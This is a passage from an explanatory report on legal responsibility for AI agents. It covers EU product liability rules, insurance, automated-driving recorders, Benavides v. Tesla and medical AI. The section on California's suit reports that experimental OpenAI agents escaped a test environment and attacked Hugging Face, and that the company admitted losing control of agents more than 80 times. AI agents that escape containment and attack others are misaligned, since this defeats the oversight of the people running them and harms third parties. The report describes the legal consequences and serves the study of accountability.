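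Small differences in accuracy between papers mean little. A judge that read the whole log at once found the right step 17.9% of the time in one of Deng and colleagues' tests and 25.5% of the time in Du and Chen's, even though Du and Chen used an older model.

A newer test, Who&When Pro, has 12,326 labelled failures. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, these were made by replaying the start of each run and then inserting one error. On a sample of 300 text runs, Deng and colleagues found the right step up to 80.3% of the time, and a judge that read the whole log found it about 70% of the time. Planted errors are apparently much easier to find than natural ones, and planting them gives each run a specific mistake to find.

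Natural failures often have no single step that made success impossible. Naagarajan and Streif used replay to examine 596 failed customer-service runs and found such a step in only 66. In most of the others, the agent gave up when it could still have reached the goal. A method that must always pick a step will pick one even in runs that have no such step.

*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) makes more modest claims. It describes a way to find the earlier messages and data behind an agent's action, but warns that the resulting chains do not assign responsibility to individuals.

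### Human decisions in a replay

Audita's guarantee of exact replay assumes that investigators can rerun every component. Du and Chen include human supervisors among the participants but do not explain how investigators would rerun a supervisor's part.

For an action, the replay can avoid part of this problem. To test Clinician A's approval, a program removes it, without predicting how A thinks. But the program still has to assume either that Clinician B would have approved the dose anyway, which makes A's degree 1/2, or that B would have copied A's refusal, which makes the degree 1.

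Omissions require a different method. In the simulated accidents, the supervisor is a program. When it fails to send a halt that its registered duty required, the replay inserts one, using the sensor readings from the time. This is a sensible way to test whether the omission mattered, but it assumes that the supervisor could have done its duty.

The hospital supervisor in the earlier example can stop any pump within 30 seconds but needs two minutes to check a dose. If the hospital had registered a duty for her to stop every overdose before the pump starts, the replay would insert a stop at 29 seconds, preventing the overdose. Audita would find that she had breached her duty and give her a degree of 1. The theorem that protects innocent participants would not apply to her, because it covers only those who complied with their duties.

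Audita can also assess a breach against what a reasonable agent would have done, which might excuse her. But someone would have to write that standard as a rule a program can apply, and the rule would have to allow two minutes for checking a dose.

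## Liability and the use of evidence

Even when someone is found to have breached a duty and caused harm, a court must apply a rule of liability before the patient in the dosing example is entitled to any money. Different rules require different facts.

### How facts become a debt

Suppose the overdose costs the patient €100,000 in care and lost earnings. Under negligence law, a party must pay if it owed the patient a duty of reasonable care, breached that duty and so caused the loss. English and American courts normally require each of these to be more likely than not. A clinician who approved a tenfold dose without comparing it with the limit would probably be negligent.

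Strict product liability requires a defect rather than a breach of duty. A developer that took every reasonable precaution still has to pay if a defect made its program unsafe and caused the harm.

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for its employees' negligence at work, so the patient could sue the hospital over the clinicians' approvals. The rule does not cover the AI agent's mistake, because the agent is not an employee and has no legal duties to breach. The patient could still argue that the hospital itself was negligent, for example because it never tested the checking program.

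Comparative fault reduces compensation when the victim was partly to blame. If the patient ignored an instruction to report dizziness and the court set her share of the fault at 20%, she would receive €80,000.

Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole loss from any liable party, which can then recover part of it from the others. Suppose both developers are liable for defective products, the hospital is liable for its clinicians, and a court divides the loss between them 50:20:30:

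| Party | Degree of responsibility | Most the patient can collect from it | Final share | Final share if the checking program's developer is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's developer | 1 | €100,000 | €50,000 | €62,500 |
| Checking program's developer | 1 | €100,000 | €20,000 | €0 |
| Hospital | 1/2 for each clinician | €100,000 | €30,000 | €37,500 |
| Pump's manufacturer | 1 | €0 | €0 | €0 |

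The patient never receives more than €100,000 in total. The degrees are those of each party's software, staff or device, and they do not predict what the party pays. The pump was as decisive as the agent, but its manufacturer owes nothing because the pump worked properly. The bankruptcy changes three parties' final shares, even though the accident is the same. In American states that have abolished joint and several liability, the other two parties would pay only their original shares and the patient would lose €20,000.

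### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It explicitly counts software as a product, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original cutoff was 9 December, but the old rules covered only products from before that date, so neither set of rules would have covered a product launched on 9 December. A correction in May 2026 moved the cutoff to 8 December. Dosing software already on sale stays under the old rules.

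A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release and its foreseeable interactions with other products. If a product is meant to prevent damage, as the checking program is, they must also consider whether it failed to do so.

Manufacturers, including makers of defective components, are liable first. The hospital would count as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the agent outside the developer's control and then put it into service. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. But *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (Michot and Kristensen, 2026) points out that a company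 that builds such software into its own commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

Several provisions block familiar excuses:

- A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product's release. It cannot do so if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control.
- The manufacturer's liability does not shrink because a third party also contributed. A developer therefore cannot pay the patient less by pointing to the clinicians who approved the dose.
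- A contract cannot limit what the manufacturer owes the injured person under the Directive. A cap like the $100 one in Anthropic's consumer terms would have no effect on such a claim.

One remaining defence that matters for systems that learn is that a manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under the manufacturer's control. The maker of Matthias's Mars rover might try this argument on Earth, but it would have to prove that the defect was undiscoverable. Failing to predict one particular mistake would not be enough. Finland's draft law leaves this defence out, according to a post by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026).

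Only natural persons can claim under the Directive, and only for death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property not used purely for professional purposes, and loss of data not used professionally. A business that loses money because an agent ordered the wrong goods has no claim under it.

### Disclosure and presumptions

The patient normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But much of the evidence about a program is on its developer's computers. Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to consider trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which helps when the evidence is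 a log with millions of entries.

Article 10 then allows the claimant to rely on presumptions, each of which the defendant may rebut:

| What the court has before it | What it presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to protect against this kind of harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary use | Defect |
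| The product is defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

Suppose a developer first sells the checking program in January 2027. The overdose happens a year later, and the patient sues the developer for €100,000:

1. The patient presents the order for 50 mg, the limit of 5 mg and the pump's record of delivering the full dose. A clinician testifies that no alert appeared. This makes the claim plausible.
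2. The court orders the developer to disclose its alert log and the test report for the latest update.
3. The developer has both but produces neither, so the court presumes that the program was defective.
4. An overdose is typical of a program that fails to warn about excessive doses, so the court also presumes causation.
5. The patient still has to prove the €100,000 loss, and does so with medical bills and payslips.
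6. The developer can try to rebut the presumptions. It might show that the program sent an alert and the hospital's screen failed to display it. Without the log, this will be hard.
7. If the rebuttal fails, the developer pays the full €100,000. It can then seek contributions from the agent's developer under the Directive, and from the hospital if national law allows.

The court would have found the program defective without learning whether it worked. That may be unfair to a developer who kept poor records but wrote good software, though the developer was in the best position to avoid the mistake. In a March statement published by the Bundestag (2026), the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry urged lawmakers to preserve procedural fairness in the disclosure rules.

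The result is much less certain if the log no longer exists. Article 9 covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", which may not include a deleted log. Michot and Kristensen note that the Directive does not define failure to disclose, so national laws and courts will have to decide what counts. This could matter often, because the AI Act will require companies to keep logs for only six months in some cases, while the patient has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and whom to sue. The right to compensation usually expires ten years after the product's release, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

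### Which countries have adopted it

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. By August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other states had drafts, seven had taken initial steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known progress.

Germany's parliament has since passed a law, in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the new rules cover apps, other software and AI from 9 December. In a state that misses the deadline, victims generally cannot rely on the Directive itself against a private company. They have to use existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as possible.

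The national versions differ on evidence. Denmark's draft lets courts order a defendant to create new documents by compiling existing information. Finland's allows orders only about how to present existing evidence, and rules out fines for disobeying them. Finland and Sweden also use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make it easier for patients to benefit from the last presumption in the table. Reed Smith questions whether the Directive permits this, since states generally may not adopt rules stricter or more lenient than the Directive's.

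### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive does not help a patient who wants to show that the hospital used a sound product carelessly. The European Commission proposed a second law for such claims, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It abandoned the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The proposal would have kept the requirement of fault but made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence, and could have presumed a breach of duty if a provider or user refused. Courts would also have presumed causation when the claimant had established the defendant's fault, the fault had probably influenced the AI system's output, and the output had led to the damage.

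Suppose the hospital lets the agent order routine doses without approval. The developer's instructions require a weekly review of the agent's orders, but the hospital never does one. After an overdose, the patient would have had to prove that the hospital skipped the reviews and that the order caused harm. The court could then have presumed that the missed reviews led to the bad order, and the hospital would have had to disprove it.

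The proposal might not have helped in the original dosing example. Its preamble excluded harm from a human decision that merely took an AI system's advice into account, on the grounds that investigators can trace such harm to a person. Two clinicians approved the overdose, so the hospital could have argued that the exclusion applied. The exclusion would have given companies another reason to add a human approval, even a superficial one.

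Without the proposal, each country's ordinary rules of evidence govern claims against careless users of AI, claims for purely financial loss and claims by businesses. The patient can still sue the hospital for negligence, but EU product liability law gives her no presumption against the hospital unless it counts as a manufacturer.

### Who should bear the loss?

Legal economists often argue that the party best placed to control a risk should be liable for it. Guido Calabresi called this party the cheapest cost avoider. For example, the agent's developer might be able to block excessive doses for €5,000, while the hospital would have to spend €60,000 on another pharmacist. Making the developer liable gives it a reason to take the cheaper precaution. But a court may have to study the whole accident to find out who could have prevented it most cheaply. If the parties can't predict what the court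 will decide, each may wait for the other to act.

Strict liability for developers avoids much of this inquiry. A developer that has to pay for every defect may test more, or may decide not to release a risky product, a step that a court reviewing its precautions would rarely require. The main objection is that the developer may have to pay for harm that its customers could easily have prevented.

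In 2020, the European Parliament proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. Operators choose where to use a system and benefit from using it, and victims can usually identify them easily. But an operator such as a hospital cannot repair a model it rents over the internet. The Product Liability Directive in effect combines strict liability for the developer with ordinary negligence liability for the hospital. This seems better than holding only one of them liable, because both have a reason to be careful.

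None of these rules helps a patient if the liable party has no money. Compulsory insurance would solve that problem, as it does for cars, and higher premiums would discourage risky systems. But insurers need data on past losses to set premiums, and AI agents have a short history. Their failures may also happen all at once. A car accident usually involves a few vehicles, whereas one faulty update to a dosing agent could injure 5,000 patients in one night. At €100,000 each, that would cost €500 million.

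A more radical idea is to make the AI system a legal person, so that it could be a party to a lawsuit. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons". The best argument for this is that companies are already legal persons without having minds, and a victim could sue one well-funded entity instead of working out which of many contributors was responsible. But an AI system has only the money that somebody gives it. If its developer gave it €20,000 and the law protected everyone else from liability, the patient would recover only €20,000 of the €100,000 loss. Requiring the system to hold enough capital to cover the whole loss would amount to compulsory insurance. The European Parliament concluded in 2020 that legal personality for AI systems was unnecessary.

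### Insurance for AI agents

Some insurers have become less willing to cover AI. Verisk, a company that writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest stops general liability policies from covering injury and property damage linked to generative AI. It defines generative AI to include any model that is trained on data and can create text, code or other responses, which would include most AI agents. Many claims about medical treatment fall under separate malpractice policies, so a hospital would have to check each policy.

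W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, had already drafted a wider exclusion for professional liability and some other policies. It excluded claims involving any actual or alleged use of AI. If the hospital's policy had such a clause, the hospital might also lose cover for the clinicians' mistakes, because they were approving an AI agent's proposal.

Other insurers sell specialised cover. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering a policy with Lloyd's of London insurers for losses caused by AI errors, which pays if the system performs worse than initially expected. The policy might cover losses if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, but it might not cover a single mistake by a chatbot that is still 95% accurate. To make a claim, a company therefore needs records of the system's performance before and after the decline.

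### California's suit against OpenAI

A pending case in California may show how far a developer is responsible for what its agents do. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which concerns interference with rights a community shares, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

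The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in an exploitable environment without proper oversight, missed or ignored earlier signs of escape, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. This argument requires only that someone at OpenAI decided how to run the tests, even if no one there chose the attack.

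OpenAI answers that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the company says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. A widespread problem is still foreseeable, so pointing to other labs may help more with the accusation of unfairness than with the one about foresight.

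California wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times. If a court counted 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), which is small for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of people a statement misled, but the orders to change OpenAI's practices would probably matter more than the penalties.

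The case will not settle how to compensate the victims of an agent's mistake, because California is not suing for Hugging Face's losses. Florida's earlier suit over ChatGPT bears more directly on that question, since it includes claims of negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. Four nonprofits have also sued OpenAI and four other AI developers over their agents' conduct. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same California statute and likewise seeks court orders instead of compensation.

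California alleges that OpenAI refused to describe all the incidents it knew of and supplied mostly public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. Park reports that a coalition of 15 states has separately made a formal demand that the company preserve evidence about the attack.

### Do records protect the party that keeps them?

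A good log is evidence for a party that behaved well and against one that did not. Companies have to decide what to record before they know whether the log will help or hurt their case.

Suppose 100 patients each sue a developer for €100,000, and its program was defective in 50 of the cases. If the developer keeps and discloses complete logs, those 50 patients win and it pays €5 million. If it has no logs and the law has no presumptions, perhaps only 30 patients can prove their claims, so it pays €3 million. Keeping logs would then cost it €2 million. But suppose a court presumes a defect whenever logs are missing, and the developer can rebut this in only 10 cases. It would pay €9 million without logs, so keeping them would save it €4 million.

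Under the Product Liability Directive, this incentive clearly applies to a developer that has logs and withholds them. The incentive is weaker for a developer that never made any, because a court cannot order it to disclose logs that do not exist. The patient would have to use another presumption, such as the one for obvious malfunctions. Once the AI Act's logging duties apply, she could also argue that missing logs break a mandatory safety rule. But she would have to persuade the court that the rule was meant to protect against overdoses, and the developer could reply that logs only help to explain overdoses.

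American federal courts are more forgiving of lost electronic records. They can tell a jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of them. A company could usually delete logs routinely after six months and be safe, as long as it stopped once it had reason to expect a lawsuit.

Disclosure may also discourage people from writing down their doubts. The medical director's signed estimate of a residual risk could show that the hospital took care, or that it knew about the danger and went ahead. The estimate matters less in a strict liability claim against a developer, since the patient does not have to prove what the developer knew. Reed Smith advises companies to organise their safety records before claims arrive and to protect confidential legal advice. It warns that many EU countries do not protect communications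 with a company's own lawyers, so a patient may be able to use an engineer's email to the legal department about missing alerts as evidence.

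## Responsibility in road transport

Traffic law places most of its duties on the driver. When software steers and brakes, the law has to specify which party bears those duties, and someone has to prove when the software was driving.

### Who counts as the driver

The engineering body SAE sorts driving automation into levels, three of which matter most here. At Level 2, software steers and controls the speed, but a person must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the software does all the driving in certain conditions, such as on a motorway, and the person may look away but must take over when asked. Level 4 cars, such as robotaxis, need no one to take over as long as they stay within the conditions they were designed for.

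A Level 2 system leaves the person as the driver. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers such systems and has applied since September 2024. A Level 4 car may have nobody aboard who could drive, so the duties have to fall on a company. Level 3 is the hardest case because responsibility can change hands during a journey. Working out who was responsible may then depend on a few seconds of data that only the car recorded. SAE's *J3197_202107 Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a recommended format for such records, notes that the driving system could be the only witness of a collision.

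### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems (Level 3 and above), in two versions with largely the same technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries, including the United States, that write such rules into their own law. A country that decides it cannot adopt the global regulation must explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

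Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that it should take effect in about a month. But the formal notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to member countries on 30 July allows six months for objections. The regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries object.

To get approval, a manufacturer must present a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Gardner (2026), a lawyer at Shoosmiths, explains that the evidence must combine simulation, controlled tests and real-world data. The rules rely more on this argument and on monitoring cars after sale than on strict pass-or-fail tests, as Japan's representative told the forum (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

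A program could check that every claim in a safety case has evidence attached, but someone must judge whether the evidence shows that the system drives at least as well as a competent and careful human, which is a vague standard. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objected to the January draft because the draft gave no way to measure how well such a driver drives. It also objected that a rule that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions" was unachievable. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety also aims to keep the system from causing collisions, but only by stating numerical limits on how other road users may behave.

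The draft also required an independent review of the safety case. The Alliance asked whether the reviewer could work for the manufacturer, and who would be responsible if the reviewer approved a safety case and a fault emerged later. Responsibility should be settled before the first accident, because otherwise the manufacturer will cite the reviewer's approval and the reviewer will blame the evidence the manufacturer supplied.

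After approval, manufacturers must monitor their cars and report safety-related incidents. The Alliance complained that the draft's threshold of "medical attention" could cover someone who goes to a pharmacy for a bandage. Similarly, a car might need towing because of minor damage to a sensor. Such reports would be a poor measure of how badly people were hurt, but a regulator looking for a recurring fault may still want them, since the same mistake can cause either a scratch or a death.

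### What the recorder stores

Cars have carried event data recorders for years, but these typically save data only if a crash is severe enough to set off the airbags, so they may not record a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) gives this as one reason for a new recorder, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). Chen and Hynd advised the British government on what data the DSSAD should store while the UN rules were still in draft.

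The DSSAD keeps two main kinds of data. One is a list of time-stamped events, and the other is a detailed recording around a trigger such as a collision. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* summarises both, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) gives the interval for camera images, which the final amendments made mandatory:

| Data | Examples | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| Time-stamped events | System switched on or off, car leaves the conditions it was designed for, system falls back to a safe stop | The moment of each event |
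| Detailed measurements | The car's motion, sensor information | Around the trigger |
| Camera images | The scene recorded by the car's cameras | 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after |

Chen and Hynd's description of the DSSAD also includes takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres, severe failures and the person's own use of the controls.

Investigators can retrieve the data through an electronic connection that follows a public standard. Anyone in the driver's seat can see on the car's display whether the system was on or off, but data protection rules restrict access to the exact times, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The January draft gave access to "authorized entities" without defining them. Each country's law will determine whether a police officer, an insurer or an injured cyclist can get the full record, and how easily.

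National rules vary on how long someone must keep the file containing the 14 seconds of images. Since 2017, Germany has required cars with automated driving to record changes of control. Its law requires these records to be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. Six months is short if nobody realises at first that the driving system played a part. In 2022 the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Britain, recommended keeping data for 39 months, slightly longer than the three years people usually have to sue for an injury.

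### A takeover request before a crash

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling along a motorway at 25 m/s (90 km/h). A maintenance lorry has stopped in the lane ahead. The car asks the person to take over, the person does so, and the car hits the lorry. The recorder contains:

| Seconds before impact | Entry | Who was driving |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | System switched on | Software |
| 12 | System requests takeover | Software |
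| 7 | Camera images begin | Software |
| 6 | Person turns the wheel and the system switches off | Person |
| 1.5 | Person brakes at 8 m/s² | Person |
| 0 | Collision detected | Person |

The entry at 6 seconds shows who was in control at impact, and the entry at 12 seconds shows that the car gave a warning. A program can establish both facts if the clock is right and nobody has altered the record.

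The record also allows a calculation of how much room the person had. Without braking, the car would have covered 150 m in the last 6 seconds, and braking reduced this by 9 m, so the lorry was 141 m ahead at the takeover. Stopping from 25 m/s at 8 m/s² takes 39 m. The person therefore had

(141 − 39)/25 = 4.1 seconds

to notice the lorry and begin braking, but took 4.5.

It is still unresolved whether those 0.4 seconds amount to carelessness, and whether the person meant to take over or only knocked the wheel while reaching for something. The system's conduct is also in question, because it could have issued the takeover request a minute earlier if the roadworks were on its map. The images may not help, because they begin 5 seconds after the request. They would show what the cameras saw at the time of the request only if the request had triggered a separate recording.

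Looking only at who was in control at the moment of impact can also be misleading. If a system switches itself off half a second before a crash, the record accurately shows that the person was in control. American regulators avoid this problem in their crash reporting by counting any crash in which the system was in use during the previous 30 seconds.

Another complication arises when a car switches from automated driving to Level 2 assistance, because the person becomes the driver while software is still steering. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working group has listed these transitions, switching the system off, and the DSSAD as topics for later changes to the rules.

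### Britain, China and California

The UN rules concern the approval of vehicles, so national or state law decides who answers for a crash.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a new party, the authorised self-driving entity, which is responsible for how the car drives itself and will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer. While the system is driving, the person in the driver's seat, called the "user-in-charge", cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding that arise from how the car drives. The person must still arrange insurance and make sure children wear seat belts. The immunity ends when the person takes control, or when the time allowed after a takeover request runs out. If the car needs no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems such as breakdowns.

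Under an earlier British law, from 2018, the insurer first pays the injured person if the car was driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The injured person does not have to show what was wrong with the software. Chen and Hynd write that a record showing the system in control would establish that the authorised entity is legally liable, but this is too simple for such a claim.

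Most of this has not yet taken effect. The Act became law in May 2024, but nobody can be a user-in-charge until the government has authorised a car. In July 2026 Gardner said the detailed rules on authorisation, operator licensing and monitoring were still to come. The government aims to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

China's 2026 draft traffic law would make the carmaker liable while a Level 3 system is engaged. The city of Shenzhen has had its own rules since 2022. When the car is at fault in an accident, the driver pays, or the owner or manager if the car is driverless. Whoever pays can then claim from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. The national draft would remove that extra step for Level 3 cars. It would also give carmakers a reason to hand back control as soon as a crash looks likely, which would make an independent record of the timing more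 important.

California's new rules deal with traffic offences instead of compensation. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a driverless Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket, because there was no driver to name on it. Since July 2026, officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice is not a fine, but the department can restrict or suspend the company's permit, which could cost the company far more than a ticket.

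| Place | Who answers while the software drives | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | The authorised entity for how the car drives, with the insurer paying victims first | Not yet for user-in-charge immunity |
| China | The carmaker, at Level 3 | No, this is a draft |
| California | The manufacturer, for traffic violations by driverless cars | Yes |

### What drivers can do in the seconds allowed

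In Britain, immunity ends at a single moment, and the Chinese draft would also tie liability to whether the system is engaged, but people regain their understanding of a situation more gradually.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control at 70 mph when nothing urgent was happening. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for those who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. Individual times ranged from under 2 seconds to almost 26.

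Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 experiments in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found that drivers took over faster on average in urgent situations and more slowly when using a handheld device. Faster responses may also be worse. In *"Take over!"* (2013), Christian Gold and colleagues compared warnings 5 and 7 seconds before an obstacle and found that drivers given the shorter warning decided sooner but generally drove worse.

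Drivers who take back the wheel from an automated system may not drive well at first. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

An earlier UN regulation, on automated lane keeping, normally gives the person at least 10 seconds before the car begins to stop itself. Judging by Eriksson and Stanton's results, most people would have their hands on the wheel by then, but a few would not, and many would still be steering unsteadily. All these experiments measured people who knew they were in a study. Someone who has let the car drive for an hour every day for a year may be slower, or may have become used to the requests.

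The new UN rules address part of this problem. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a post by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that a system that relies on a person must check that the person is ready before handing over control, and must bring the car to a safe state if nobody responds. The Alliance complained that the draft did not define "awake" and "correctly seated" clearly enough. Clearer definitions would help a program check compliance, but the person in the worked example could have been awake, correctly seated and still unaware of the lorry.

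The moment of takeover is a reasonable basis for deciding who had the driver's duties, since somebody must always have them, but a poor basis for deciding who was at fault. The person who braked after 4.5 seconds had a duty to avoid the lorry, but a court should compare them with a careful person who had also just looked up from a book. British law allows this because the test for careless driving takes account of what a careful driver could be expected to be aware of. The authorised entity's decision to request a takeover only 12 seconds before impact should remain open to examination, even though the person was driving when the car crashed.

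### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida case shows how a jury can divide fault when a person remains the driver. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The car went through a T-junction at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked car, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

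McGee accepted that he had been careless and settled with the victims. They also sued Tesla, arguing that Autopilot was defective because drivers could use it on roads it was not designed for, and that Tesla had not warned them properly. Tesla replied that McGee alone had caused the crash. On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla:

| Item | Amount |
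|---|---|
| Compensation for the whole loss | $129 million |
| Tesla's 33% share | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Total against Tesla | $242.6 million |

Florida generally makes each party pay only its own percentage of the damages, so the victims could not collect McGee's 67% from Tesla. The jury set the percentages by comparing how badly each had behaved, for which there is no formula. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility measures something different. If the crash would not have happened without McGee's inattention, and would not have happened without Tesla's design, each has a degree of 1.

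The two sides also fought over the car's data. The victims' lawyers asked for the car's record of the crash, which Tesla said it could not find. An expert working for the victims then examined the car's Autopilot computer and found that the car had sent the record to Tesla within minutes of the crash and had deleted its own copy. Tesla's lawyers conceded that the company had handled the request badly but denied that it had hidden anything. The recovered data helped the victims show what the car had detected before the impact.

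The dispute was about whether Tesla would produce the record, not whether anyone had altered it, so a hash chain would not have solved the problem. A file that stays in the car and that outsiders can read would have helped. But even if the United States had adopted the new UN rules, they would not have required a DSSAD in McGee's car, because they require one only for automated driving systems and Autopilot was driver assistance.

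In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused Tesla's request for a new trial or a judgment in its favour. Tesla had said after the verdict that it would appeal. It had also argued that an agreement made before the trial limited punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $170 million. The victims' lawyers said the limit was three times the whole $129 million in compensation, which would be well above the $200 million in punitive damages.

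### How much to record

Carmakers and their suppliers supported the UN rules but want the recorder to store less. CLEPA, the European association of automotive suppliers, warns in *Shaping the standard* that keeping non-essential data would raise cloud storage costs and complicate vehicle design. The Alliance adds that nobody has published a proper estimate of the costs, and that small manufacturers could struggle most with them.

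Storing the crash recording itself seems to cost little. If a car has eight cameras that each save ten 200-kilobyte images a second, 14 seconds of images take up 224 megabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Cost is a stronger objection if regulators want cars to upload data continuously or save a recording every time someone brakes hard. Chen and Hynd's team tried to limit the burden by separating the data investigators must have from the data that would merely be useful.

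The privacy objection is stronger. A recorder that can show whether someone was ready to drive may also record where they were looking, and the Alliance notes that more than 20 American states treat biometric data as sensitive. The Alliance also objects to making location data available through the car's entertainment screen, where a passenger or later owner might see it, and asks what legal process the police would need to read the recorder.

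To work out what happened in one crash, investigators need to know who was in control, what the system detected, and what it prompted the person to do, but they rarely need a history of someone's journeys. A short recording around each collision and a list of control changes would provide most of what they need with little tracking. These records would not be enough for faults that appear only across many cars, but regulators could often use incident reports with names and exact locations removed.

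The Alliance's remaining concern is lawsuits. It points out that American courts give claimants unusually broad access to a company's documents, and asks that internal safety analyses be protected from use as admissions. Such protection might encourage engineers to write down their doubts. If it also covered the recorder's data, people in the position of Benavides's family could have the data but be unable to use it in court.

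## Responsibility in medicine

A Level 3 car can record the moment the driving passes from software to a person. Most medical AI has no such moment, because the software only gives advice and a clinician makes the decision. A harmed patient therefore usually considers suing the clinician first, even if the advice was wrong.

### Clinician, hospital and software maker

The test of a clinician's negligence is what a reasonably careful colleague would have done. According to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026), US malpractice law holds physicians accountable whether or not they used AI, and hospitals may share the liability. Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall University, told the journal that software companies typically face little risk of liability.

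Liability rules in Europe vary by country. *Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) explains that patients generally have to prove negligence when they sue an individual practitioner. Claims against hospitals usually rest on a contract, and the law then typically presumes fault unless the hospital shows it was careful.

Patients may sue the clinician or hospital even when the software caused the mistake, because proving a defect in complicated software is expensive. Wei and colleagues cite a study that found only 547 product liability cases across 25 EU countries between 2000 and 2016. They add that the maker of a program that misses a tumour could argue that the program performs badly but is not unsafe. The new Product Liability Directive's test for products meant to prevent damage will make that argument harder.

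Radiologists disagree about who should be liable for harm involving AI. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

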